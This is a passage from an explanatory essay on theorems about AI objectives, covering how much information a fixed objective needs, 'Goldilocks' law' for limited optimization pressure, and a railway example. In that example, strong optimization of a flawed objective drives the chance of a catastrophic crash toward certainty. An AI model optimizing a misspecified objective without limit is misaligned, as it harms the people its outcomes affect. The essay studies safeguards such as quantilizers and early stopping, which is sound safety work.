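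The bound also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. But someone who learns that deleting one company's backups is bad can guess that deleting another's is bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value. Attainability then refers to reaching any outcome in a group.

They argue that this may not lower the requirement much, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all unattainable. That seems too pessimistic. If each of a billion outcomes in a group independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is, and the multiplier falls from a billion to about 1.6. The theorem gives good reason to think that a fixed objective can need a lot of information, but it doesn't establish how much a real one needs.

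### Too little pressure and too much

If a perfect objective is out of reach, a limited amount of optimization may still help. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. Their agent starts from the best policies available without any information about the world or people's wishes, and maximizes

λ × expected reward − KL divergence from those policies

where λ is the optimization pressure. They prove that however few bits the objective may contain, some objective and some level of pressure give a better result than the contemporary value, as long as some of the starting policies turn out better than others. Under the conditions of their lower bound, unlimited pressure on the same objective leads to catastrophe.

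The railway example shows how this can happen. Suppose the trains start with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing and equal chances of the other three results. The policy that maximizes the expression above then has the same form as Cross and colleagues' example optimizer, with λ in place of their k.

| Optimization pressure | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
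| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 99.9% | Less than 0.001 |

So an objective that is catastrophic in the limit can be useful under moderate optimization. The theorems of Cross and colleagues can't show this because they concern only the limit, but the researchers do recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers. Here, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 would also reach an average of 0.90, with about a three-in-a-million chance of a crash.

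Goldilocks' law doesn't provide a way to find the right pressure, and the useful range can be narrow. When the pressure increases from 50 to 100, the KL divergence rises only from 1.10 to 1.65 nats, but a crash becomes about 140 times as likely. In this example, we can choose the pressure only because we know that the agent is wrong about the crash.

The theorems also limit different things. Goldilocks' law limits behavioural divergence, while the lower bound concerns the information in the objective and does not limit the agent. Cross and colleagues' measure, optimizing power, is closer to an outcome measure because it describes how concentrated the outcomes are, regardless of the computation the agent used.

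None of these theorems justifies a particular cap on effort. Marklund and colleagues do mention early stopping, which limits how long an agent can learn from its environment, as a practical way to restrict its capabilities. But how much an agent learns in a given time depends on the agent, so a developer would have to reset the time limit for every new model.
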